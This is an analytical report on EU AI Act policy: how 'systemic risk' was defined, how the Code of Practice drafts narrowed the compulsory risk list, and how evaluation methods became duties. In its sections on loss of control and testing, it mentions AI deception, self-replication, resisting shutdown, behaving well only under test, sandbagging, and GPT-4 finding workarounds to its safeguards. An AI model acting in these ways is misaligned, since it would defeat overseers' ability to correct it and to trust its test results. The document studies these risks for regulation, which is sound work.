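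The definition in the November draft left out fundamental rights, so a lawyer concerned about discrimination would have had to argue that it harmed "society as a whole". Eight days later the definition included fundamental rights. Parliament seems the likely source of the change, because its own rules for foundation models had named them. Parliament took credit for the stricter duties on models with systemic risk in its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Both statements are about the rules as a whole, so they are weak evidence that Parliament added fundamental rights to the definition. The compromise text marks a recital on training data as Parliament's proposal, but has no such mark on the passages about systemic risk.

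The addition may also have been routine. In a January 2024 note, the presidency told member states that references to risk elsewhere in the law covered health, safety and fundamental rights, "in line with the Council's mandate" (Council of the European Union). Governments therefore had no general objection to the term. The note also confirms that the law excludes national security, which probably explains why "national security" became "public security".

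Some of the new wording recognisably comes from the DSA. The final definition refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and the DSA requires platforms to assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on rights. The negotiators had access to the DSA's phrase because the presidency's November note had used it in a recital about platforms.

The market condition is easier to trace. The presidency's separate test for the upper tier was whether a model had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", based on how widely businesses used it. The negotiators dropped that test, but the same words reappeared in the definition of systemic risk, where they limit which risks count.

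The compromise text and the version that governments received on 26 January 2024 required a systemic risk to have both a market impact due to reach and negative effects on one of the listed interests. The final text says "or due to", so a dangerous model with few users can pose a systemic risk if the harm itself would be large enough to affect the market. Safety researchers had good reason to want this change, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. The January version was still subject to revision by lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws in all the official languages, and the change may date from that stage.

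### What Recital 110 adds

The compromise text also contained an early version of Recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk, starting with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Such risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and they can arise at any point in its life. The recital also lists factors that influence these risks, such as the model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

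A second list covers risks that "international approaches" have identified:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control because a model does not follow human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
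- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

All three meanings appear here. The chain reaction is the financial meaning, illegal content and disinformation come from platform regulation, and self-copying models are a typical concern of safety researchers. The drafters seem to have included all three without choosing between them.

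Kutterer's example of "international approaches" is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Much of the recital's second list repeats that code almost word for word, including the item on self-copying models. So the safety vocabulary probably reached the AI Act through a diplomatic text, and its presence does not show that safety researchers persuaded EU policymakers.

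The recital alone cannot make discrimination a systemic risk, although a provider could read it that way because discrimination appears in both lists. A recital can only help to interpret the article, which still requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### What "specific" requires

Hacker and colleagues found three ways to read this condition. Under the strictest, a category of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, must be absent from less advanced models, so hardly anything would qualify. Kutterer had already noticed this problem in OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-4, where most of the listed risks had also appeared in smaller predecessors. One new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

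Under a comparative reading, the test is whether the risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models. This reading fits the AI Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, since both are matters of degree. It also fits Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with capability.

Under the loosest reading, the risk need only come from something the most advanced models can do, such as write text, even if older models can do it too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this reading but concede that it does not fit the rest of the law. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have these capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the comparative reading prevails. Under that reading, a serious risk falls outside the definition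 if older models pose it to about the same extent.

They also argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not put a model in the upper tier, because a very capable model might have near-perfect safeguards and pose little risk. The Commission's guidelines largely rule out this argument, since a provider that contests its classification has to argue about capabilities. In practice, the definition probably affects what providers have to look for more than which models the law covers.

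### Three test cases

The table applies the definition to three kinds of harm under a narrow and a broad reading. The narrow reading uses the comparative view of "specific" and treats the Union market as purely economic. The broad reading uses the loosest view of "specific" and treats the market as including the rights EU law protects within it.

| Condition | Discrimination at scale | False outputs at scale | Help with biological weapons |
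|---|---|---|---|
| Harms a listed interest | Yes, fundamental rights | Yes, society and sometimes individual rights | Yes, public health and security |
| Specific, narrow reading | Disputed | Probably not | Yes, if the model helps much more than older ones |
| Specific, broad reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market impact, narrow reading | Arguable, through jobs, credit and insurance | Hard to show | Yes, if an attack would be large |
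| Market impact, broad reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can spread across the value chain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if products built on the model keep the ability |

If a language model ranks women lower than men, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. The dispute is over whether advanced models discriminate more. Hacker and colleagues reviewed the research and found mixed evidence. Larger models trained on human or AI feedback show some explicit biases less, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI families. The researchers still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

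The evidence does not justify stating that conclusion so confidently. Wide use concerns reach, and a cheap older model can have more users than an expensive new one. The market condition is easier to meet, because biased hiring keeps people out of jobs they would do well and biased credit scoring prevents some groups from getting loans.

Models sometimes produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Newer models generally do this less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Chelli and others that found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the lower rate in the newer one makes it harder to argue that the problem is specific to frontier models.

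A more advanced model might still do more harm even if it makes fewer errors, because its mistakes sound more convincing and come with plausible-looking sources. Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to recognition at best. Recognition would require evidence about how people act on false answers, which error rates alone cannot provide.

The comparative reading works well for biological weapons. An older model might repeat a textbook, while a more advanced one might help a user solve practical problems. Hacker and colleagues accept that the risk would be specific if the advanced model helped attackers significantly more. On the strictest reading, even this risk would not count as specific if older models offered any help at all, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

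The comparative reading has an odd consequence, however. If one model gives dangerous help this year and twenty cheaper ones can do the same next year, the public is in more danger, but the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

The condition on spread also fits the weapons case poorly, because a weapon could come from a single user's conversation with a model, whereas bias causes harm by passing from a model into many products. The weapons case meets the condition only if it is enough for the dangerous ability to spread to other products, even if the harm does not.

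During drafting, the wording of the market condition was used to measure a model's reach among businesses, so there is little reason to think that legislators meant it to exclude harm to rights. Hacker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU's market. They also point out that the DSA rests on the same treaty article as the AI Act and has no market condition.

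### The argument for a wider definition

Hacker and Edwards had both criticised earlier drafts of the AI Act. Their paper with Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, for the 2026 FAccT conference, argues that the final definition is too narrow. From definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues drew four criteria for a systemic risk:

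- the harm is large in scale and scope;
- it damages groups or institutions in ways that go beyond the sum of individual injuries;
- it may be irreversible;
- it arises in a complex system, where connections between the parts make its spread hard to predict.

ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. By these criteria, the error seriously harmed him but does not count as a systemic risk as long as such cases remain rare. Widespread falsehoods that weaken trust in courts, elections and the news would count as a systemic risk.

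They also distinguished four levels at which such risks arise:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| One model | Bias in a leading model spreads into hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Institutions use similar models, which all react the same way and worsen a market fall |
| Model and platform | Grok generates sexual images of people without their consent, and they spread on X |
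| Model and institution | Software for predicting crime carries old biases into decisions about where to send police |

Article 3(65) deals best with risks at the level of a single model, because its definition starts from what a model can do. Risks at other levels depend on what happens around the model. A provider can test its own model before release, but it can hardly test how a rival's model and a bank's software will react to it.

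Hacker and colleagues mainly propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the question of which providers must address it, which the AI Act treats as one question. They accept that legislators may limit Article 55 to a few models based on compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Such limits spare small companies and let authorities concentrate on the most likely sources of harm, but models outside the limits may still be harmful. Hacker and colleagues would therefore remove both the link to the most advanced models and the market condition from the definition.

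One of their reasons is that a model could stop counting as one of the most advanced when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own risks have not changed. So far the fixed compute threshold has largely prevented this, because the presumption still applies to a model above 10^25 FLOP however many better ones appear. The problem would arise if the Commission raised the threshold.

Hacker and colleagues applied the four criteria to discrimination, hallucinations and the environmental effects of AI, and all three met them. A weakness of the criteria is that they include no minimum level of harm, so a provider would still have to decide how much harm is enough.

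### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts in *Regulating Uncertainty* that more careful wording would solve the problem. Carey argues that legislators did not know what general-purpose models would do and used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for that ignorance. In finance, the term describes failures inside a system that economists have studied for decades, whereas in the AI Act it mostly describes what might happen between a new technology and society, which is much harder to specify.

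Carey sees three consequences. The law makes scientific uncertainty permanent by giving it a legal name, leaves private companies to decide much of what that name covers, and creates a gap between models and systems. The duties on systemic risk apply to the model, but the harm usually happens through a product, which may escape close supervision if its use is not on the high-risk list.

The drafts support the claim about ignorance better than the final text does. The presidency's November note defined a model with systemic risk partly as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. According to the note, such models might "therefore" raise systemic risks. By 6 December the text no longer included this definition, though it kept the category that the definition had justified.

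Carey also objects that the rules sort models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without, and so abandon the graded approach that the law takes to AI systems. The classification is binary, but there is still some gradation among models with systemic risk, because the compromise text required codes of practice to make measures proportionate to the severity and probability of each risk.

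The charge of legal uncertainty is also weaker on whether the duties apply, since the compute threshold lets a company know this fairly well. The company knows far less about which dangers a regulator will later expect it to have found. Carey does not conclude that these models should go unregulated.

Kutterer had already argued that the definitions are circular, since the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities, and systemic risks are the risks specific to those capabilities. She expected this to encourage providers to contest their classification. She hoped the codes of practice would clear up much of the confusion, which left whoever would write them to define the term.

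### The case for a bounded definition

Safety researchers' arguments for regulating frontier models also support the narrow definition. Article 55 requires specialised testing of a small number of models. Testers have to know what to test for, and few people can run demanding tests for weapons or cyberattacks. If every serious social harm counts as a systemic risk, a provider may produce a long document that covers all these harms but examines few of them in depth. Hacker himself had objected in 2023 to making developers assess every hypothetical risk.

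Limiting the number of models does not fully answer this concern, because under the wider definition a few companies would still have to investigate discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage as well as weapons. Legal scholars can reply that these companies are among the richest in the world, and that if they can pay for biological-weapons tests, they can also pay for a study of bias. The disagreement is partly about whether expert attention or money is scarcer.

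The narrow definition is also easier to accept if other laws deal with the harms it leaves out, as they sometimes do. For example, ordinary image models can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so this harm is not specific to frontier models. In July 2026 legislators banned AI systems that generate such images, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban was probably quicker and clearer than waiting for providers to classify the images as a systemic risk.

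The AI Act's high-risk rules are the more natural place to address discrimination in recruitment, since they apply to the tool that ranks the candidates. But those rules do not start to apply until December 2027. Employers must already obey anti-discrimination law, though it does not require a model's developer to test for bias.

False outputs are the least well covered. The high-risk rules apply to them only in listed uses, which don't include most chatbot conversations. The DSA covers them only when a very large platform or search engine builds the model into its service. In that case, the AI Act presumes that the platform's DSA assessment also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new risks appear. A popular chatbot outside such a service could give millions of people false medical advice, and neither set of rules would clearly require its developer to assess that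 risk.

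## Which risks the Code makes companies assess

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't list any. Recital 110 gives examples, and under Article 56 a code of practice is meant to help identify the "type and nature" of these risks and their sources. The chairs of the code's Safety and Security chapter therefore had to turn a disputed definition of systemic risk into a list that companies could work through. They published four versions between November 2024 and July 2025. Weapons and cyberattacks were on the compulsory list in all four, but the chairs removed discrimination from it halfway through.

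### From six compulsory risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The chairs had not yet settled what makes a risk systemic, and asked readers which criteria to use. They also left open how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who had not consented.

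In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reduced the six risks to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". They also added a second tier of risks that signatories only had to consider. Signatories still had to assess discrimination, but only when it arose from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse.

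Assessing discrimination became optional in the third draft, although some accounts of the drafting place the change in the second. In the second draft, signatories still commit to treating "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. The confusion probably comes from that draft's new lower tier, which already included other risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy infringements, and also mentioned harm from bias.

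The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the compulsory list of risks to four and moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to assess a risk in the appendix only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps the four as "specified systemic risks" but replaces the optional appendix with examples that providers must draw on when looking for further risks.

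| Risk | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final Code, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
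| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Providers must consider it |
| Privacy | Optional | Providers must consider it | Optional | Providers must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | Open question | Providers must consider it | Optional | Providers must consider it |
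| Environment | Optional | Providers must consider it | Optional | Providers must consider it |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Providers must consider it |

The names of the compulsory risks changed less between drafts than their definitions. In the first draft, manipulation included disinformation, election interference and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The third draft borrowed from the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems and focused on models that lead people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. It no longer mentioned elections. The final definition returns to the manipulation of large populations and powerful decision-makers, and says that such manipulation could undermine democratic processes.

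The third draft restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer. The final text defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That ability is close to the corrigibility that Parliament wanted to require in 2023. The text lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all familiar from safety research, as possible causes.

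### What the final procedure requires

Under Measure 2.1, a provider must take on the four specified risks in every case and also search for others. The search has three steps:

1. **Compile a list** of risks that the model could pose and that might be systemic. The provider starts from the five interests that Article 3(65) protects, such as public health and fundamental rights. It must draw on the Code's examples and take account of research, past incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has told it.
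2. **Analyse each risk on the list.** Three "essential characteristics" come from the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread across the value chain. Six others, such as speed and irreversibility, add weight. The provider also looks at possible sources of the risk, for which the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of the model or its surroundings.
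3. **Decide which of the risks are systemic.**

For each risk that remains, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must complete the whole process at least once before placing the model on the market.

Suppose again that a language model ranks women lower in recruitment. The provider has to consider discrimination at the first step, because the Code includes non-discrimination among its examples. It might search incident databases, read the research on bias and interview people the model could affect. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a source, and the bias could clearly spread through the many products built on the model. But if the provider concludes that older models are about as biased, the risk lacks the first essential characteristic. The provider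 can then remove it from its list of risks and has no duty under this chapter to test the model for it.

The risk of sexual images made without consent would probably come off the list at the same point, because it is not specific to frontier models either. xAI agreed to consider this risk by signing this chapter, but it could have a reasonable argument for doing no more than that.

Under the Code, a provider must assess the four specified risks whether or not they pass this test. It may find that its model adds little to the danger of manipulation, for example, but only after assessing that danger. With discrimination, the provider must consider the risk but can then decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

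That discretion has limits, because providers must report their risk assessment to the AI Office, which could challenge a superficial search. The chapter's recitals also provide for good faith in cases of doubt and for the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. An official could cite both against a company that excluded discrimination as a risk because the research was mixed. Even so, the company makes the first judgement. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* raised a similar concern about an earlier version, in which providers had wide discretion over what counted as election manipulation.

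### Where the list came from

The chairs said most about their sources in the second draft. Besides the legal definition and the nature of the harm, they used three practical criteria. The risk had to be recognised in major international documents, a model's provider had to be able to assess it, and someone had to have already shown that at least part of it could be assessed. Their examples of such documents were the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, a report by a United Nations advisory body and an OECD paper on future risks.

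This influence is documented, because the drafters named the texts, one of which was Bengio's own report. Much of Recital 110 already came from the G7 code, so the G7 code reached companies through both the law and the Code.

A broader academic survey, a taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI published by Uuk and colleagues in late 2024, had less visible effect. They started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources. The taxonomy covered loss of control, but also structural discrimination, environmental harm and failures of governance.

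The taxonomy and the Code both separate kinds of risk from their sources. Article 56 makes the same distinction, and the Code's first draft had followed it before the taxonomy came out, so the similarity does not show that one borrowed from the other. The chairs did not name the taxonomy among their examples in December, and the compulsory list became shorter afterwards. If the chairs used the taxonomy at all, they more likely used it for the longer list of risks to consider.

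The Code also drew on companies' own safety frameworks, their written policies on how they will handle severe risks. The chairs published an explainer with the third draft. According to critics who quoted it, the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using". These policies mostly covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Building on them made the Code easier to sign, but it also carried over the companies' earlier choices about which risks to include.

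### The chairs' reasons for a shorter list

In notes to the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the risks they had removed "serious" but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The other laws they named were the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies.

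The first reason, based on the wording of Article 3(65), is a good one. Even Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, who want a wider definition, read the current one in much the same way. But this reason does not explain the timing. The definition was the same in December 2024, when the chairs quoted it in the second draft and still required companies to assess the risk of discrimination. The chairs later changed their minds about how strictly to apply the definition.

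The second reason, overlap with other laws, is weaker because it applies equally to manipulation, which the chairs kept on the compulsory list. The DSA requires large platforms to assess harm to elections, and the AI Act itself bans some manipulative systems. Overlap therefore cannot have been decisive on its own. Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to become optional, which may also have influenced the decision, though the chairs did not mention it.

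In a statement published with the final chapter in July 2025, its drafters wrote that the "core component" of the definition was that a risk must be specific to capabilities at the frontier. They had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

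In their notes to the third draft, the chairs wrote that leaving room for risks outside the list avoids "locking in an inappropriately small set". But this achieves little if the Commission enforces the definition as narrowly as the chairs later asked it to.

### The objections

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, had objected to the list before the chairs shortened it. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), dated 12 December, argued that the first draft's priorities would leave better-evidenced risks short of resources. Companies still had to assess the risk of discrimination at the time, so this complaint differed from the later ones. It concerned how a company divides a limited budget between harms that people already experience and dangers that researchers expect. The evidence for some of those dangers has since grown, and by June 2026 the EU's financial-stability board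 was warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier models.

Most of the criticism came after the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, replied within a week, on 18 March, with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT objected that a risk to rights would now be examined only if the model qualified for the upper tier and the risk came from the model's most advanced capabilities. In CDT's view, models that qualify are likely to be used in so many products that their scale alone will amplify existing harms.

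CDT also checked whether the other laws could do what the chairs expected of them, and found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules for systems:** Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk. Where the high-risk rules do apply, the maker of the product must deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, which may exclude a bias inside the model.
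- **The GDPR:** Regulators decide case by case whether the regulation applies to a particular model, and providers largely choose their own safeguards.
- **The DSA:** Its duty to assess risks covers only very large platforms and search engines, and many developers run neither.
- **The DMA:** It applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it does not make them assess risks to fundamental rights.

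The first gap matters most to a company that builds a hiring tool. Under the third draft, the model's developer had to document what it did to detect bias, but did not have to share that information with the company.

CDT pointed out another inconsistency. Under the AI Act, "serious incidents" include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and providers must report them. A provider could therefore have to report a kind of harm that it had no duty to look for beforehand. However, CDT was wrong to say that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, since they were on the optional list.

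CDT's best answer to the chairs accepted their test and cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If the same is true of today's most advanced models, discrimination is specific to their capabilities even on a narrow reading. Research on one dialect cannot establish this for discrimination in general, but evidence of this kind could return discrimination to the compulsory list without a change in the law.

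### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency. Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, who six months earlier had questioned the selection of the chairs, also signed. The eight complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

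They argued that the chairs had confused the test for which models belong in the upper tier with the test for which risks providers must assess. A model enters the upper tier because of its capabilities or its impact, but in their view its provider must then assess every systemic risk to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, much as the largest platforms must under the DSA. They also cited case law that reserves the essential rules on a subject to the legislature, and argued that a code of practice therefore could not narrow what Parliament and Council had agreed. They wrote that Virkkunen should reject the Code if necessary.

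The signatories came from four political groups and both sides of the trilogue, so the letter is good evidence of what these negotiators believed they had agreed. It is less convincing as a reading of the law. It quotes the interests that Article 3(65) protects but does not address the opening words, on which the chairs had relied and which require a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A court would start from the text the legislators adopted and would probably give little weight to what some of them wrote a year later. The phrase "entirely voluntary" was also too strong, because the third draft required providers to assess other risks under certain conditions.

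Like the negotiators, the AI Office had questioned whether a voluntary document was the right place to decide what the law covers. In a note to the second draft, it said that the definition of systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, so parts of the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

### Children and abuse images

A second letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), followed soon afterwards and focused on child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. Its signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European branch and The Future Society.

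They rejected the explanation that such harms arise mainly in finished products. They argued that how a company trains and fine-tunes a model affects what it produces, so the developer has to deal with the risk too. As proof that developers could identify such risks in practice, they cited a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. They also objected to using companies' safety frameworks as a starting point, because all but one of those cited in the explainer failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material.

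The letter cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report against the chairs. The report describes abuse images, biased outputs and privacy violations as "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI. This was awkward for the drafters but did not refute them, because a harm can be well established without being specific to the newest models.

The signatories also worried that independent evaluators would miss any risk a provider left out, because they only had to examine the risks the provider had identified.

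### What changed in the final text

In the final text, the chairs partly addressed the critics' objections. They removed the heading "for potential consideration" and made the search for further risks a structured process that starts from the interests named in the law. They also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk, and gave disregard for these rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values.

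The timing suggests that the letters had an effect. The civil-society groups had complained that a process of "risk investigation and discovery" had become optional, and four months later the Code contained such a process. The chairs did not confirm the connection. In their July statement, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but not the letters or fundamental rights. They also left discrimination off the compulsory list and kept the condition that had removed it.

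### Lawyers against safety researchers?

The dispute did not divide neatly between lawyers and safety researchers, though it can look that way because rights organisations led the opposition and none of the nine people who wrote the chapter held a post in law. Hacker and Edwards, both legal scholars, accepted the narrow reading as a matter of law even though they disliked the result. The Future Society, which came to the subject from AI safety, signed the letter on children. Uuk's taxonomy was broader than the Code although he works for FLI, and one of his co-authors was Kasirzadeh, who later wrote with Hacker and Edwards. Hugging Face, which also objected, is a technology company.

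Each side used methods more typical of the other. The chairs, mostly technical and policy experts, defended the shorter list by arguing from the wording of the statute, and CDT responded partly with experiments on language models.

What people wanted Article 55 to do probably predicts their positions better than their professional training does. Those who saw it as a way to make a few companies test for extreme dangers had reason to prefer a short list of risks. Critics of the third draft saw the article as one of the few duties that apply to a model's developer, and so the natural place to protect rights that the other laws cover only in part.

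### What companies have published

Companies' public frameworks from 2025 show little sign that the companies assess risks beyond the four, and some frameworks do not cover all four. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) checks eight companies against Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1. It lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

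The five frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control or speeds up AI research. None sets a threshold for discrimination, privacy violations or abuse images. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version includes harmful manipulation, but in April OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. The final Code made assessing manipulation compulsory three months after OpenAI's change.

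These documents provide little evidence of the Code's own effect, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are older than the final text and Meta is not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Companies also test for some harms that their frameworks do not cover. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published results of bias tests when releasing new models, but a poor result does not trigger the safeguards that their frameworks prescribe for weapons or cyberattacks.

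A provider may have done more in the reports it sends to the AI Office. Signatories must give the Office their unredacted framework and a report on each model, but they must publish summaries only "as necessary", according to the commitments reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*. If a company considered discrimination as a risk and then dropped it, the AI Office could ask why, but the public might never find out.

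## How testing methods became legal duties

A provider that has identified a systemic risk must assess how much of that risk its model poses. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act calls this "model evaluation". Safety researchers developed most of the methods for evaluating extreme risks, and they had barely begun that work when legislators made evaluation compulsory.

### What researchers proposed in 2023

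Developers already tested their models for bias, false statements and toxic language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 21 researchers who wrote it came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, several universities and a few other institutes.

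They described two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software. An alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do, such as whether it resists attempts to shut it down. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if these abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues harmful goals.

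Some of this work had already started. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could spread copies of itself. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack models to find their faults, tested its skill at cyberattacks and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

Shevlane and colleagues also urged policymakers to require external audits of models and to make evaluations for extreme risks part of regulation. They noted that the draft AI Act concentrated on high-risk uses, but that a model with dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a use that seemed safe.

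In the paper, the researchers acknowledged that evaluation was necessary but not sufficient. People sometimes discover an ability months after a model's release. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. If developers train models to pass the tests, good results no longer indicate low risk. The researchers compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

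### From all general-purpose models to a few

The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November 2023, which the Council of the European Union published, required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The draft added duties for models with systemic risk on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but not on testing.

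Legislators later moved the same words into the upper tier, which narrowed the duty to evaluate to models with systemic risk. They also made the duty more demanding by adding "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to Article 55(1)(a), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. Providers of other models must still document their testing and its results under Article 53, but that article does not require any particular test.

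There is no public record of who asked for the change. Stanford's CRFM is a plausible source, because its 1 December plan had also reserved adversarial testing for an upper tier. But many people in Brussels were discussing red-teaming by then.

The influence on the Code is easier to document. The title page of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Bengio and Anderljung among the chapter's nine chairs and vice-chairs. Both had co-written the paper with Shevlane, but neither belonged to the group responsible for risk assessment, so their names on the title page do not show who drafted the rules on testing. Eight of the paper's nine dangerous capabilities have a close counterpart among the Code's sources of systemic risk. The exception is political strategy, which the Code covers at most under "strategising".

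### From a scenario to a test

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code contain those rules. They apply in full before a provider places a model on the market. At other points, such as when training reaches a set amount of compute, a provider can run quicker tests that need not meet Appendix 3.

The provider chooses tests that suit the scenarios it has written for each risk. The Code, in the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, gives examples that range from sets of questions to experiments with people:

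- **Task-based evaluations** give the model a job to complete, such as breaking into a practice computer network.
- **Human uplift studies** compare people who use the model with people who do not, to see how much it helps them.
- **Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it.
- **Proxy evaluations** replace secret material, such as weapons designs, with a harmless task that needs similar skills.

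Providers must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks can miss behaviour that nobody expected.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it can do. A model may fail a task because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires testers to address both problems with techniques that are at least state of the art. At a minimum, they must get as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could, and test it with tools and software equivalent to those that ordinary users are likely to connect to it.

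A test's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. An attacker who can easily check each result will keep trying, so a single-attempt test would understate the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose about elicitation. It records details such as five-attempt scores in weapons tests and flexible limits on text length in cyber tests.

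Appendix 3 also requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test and not a product of flawed methods. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

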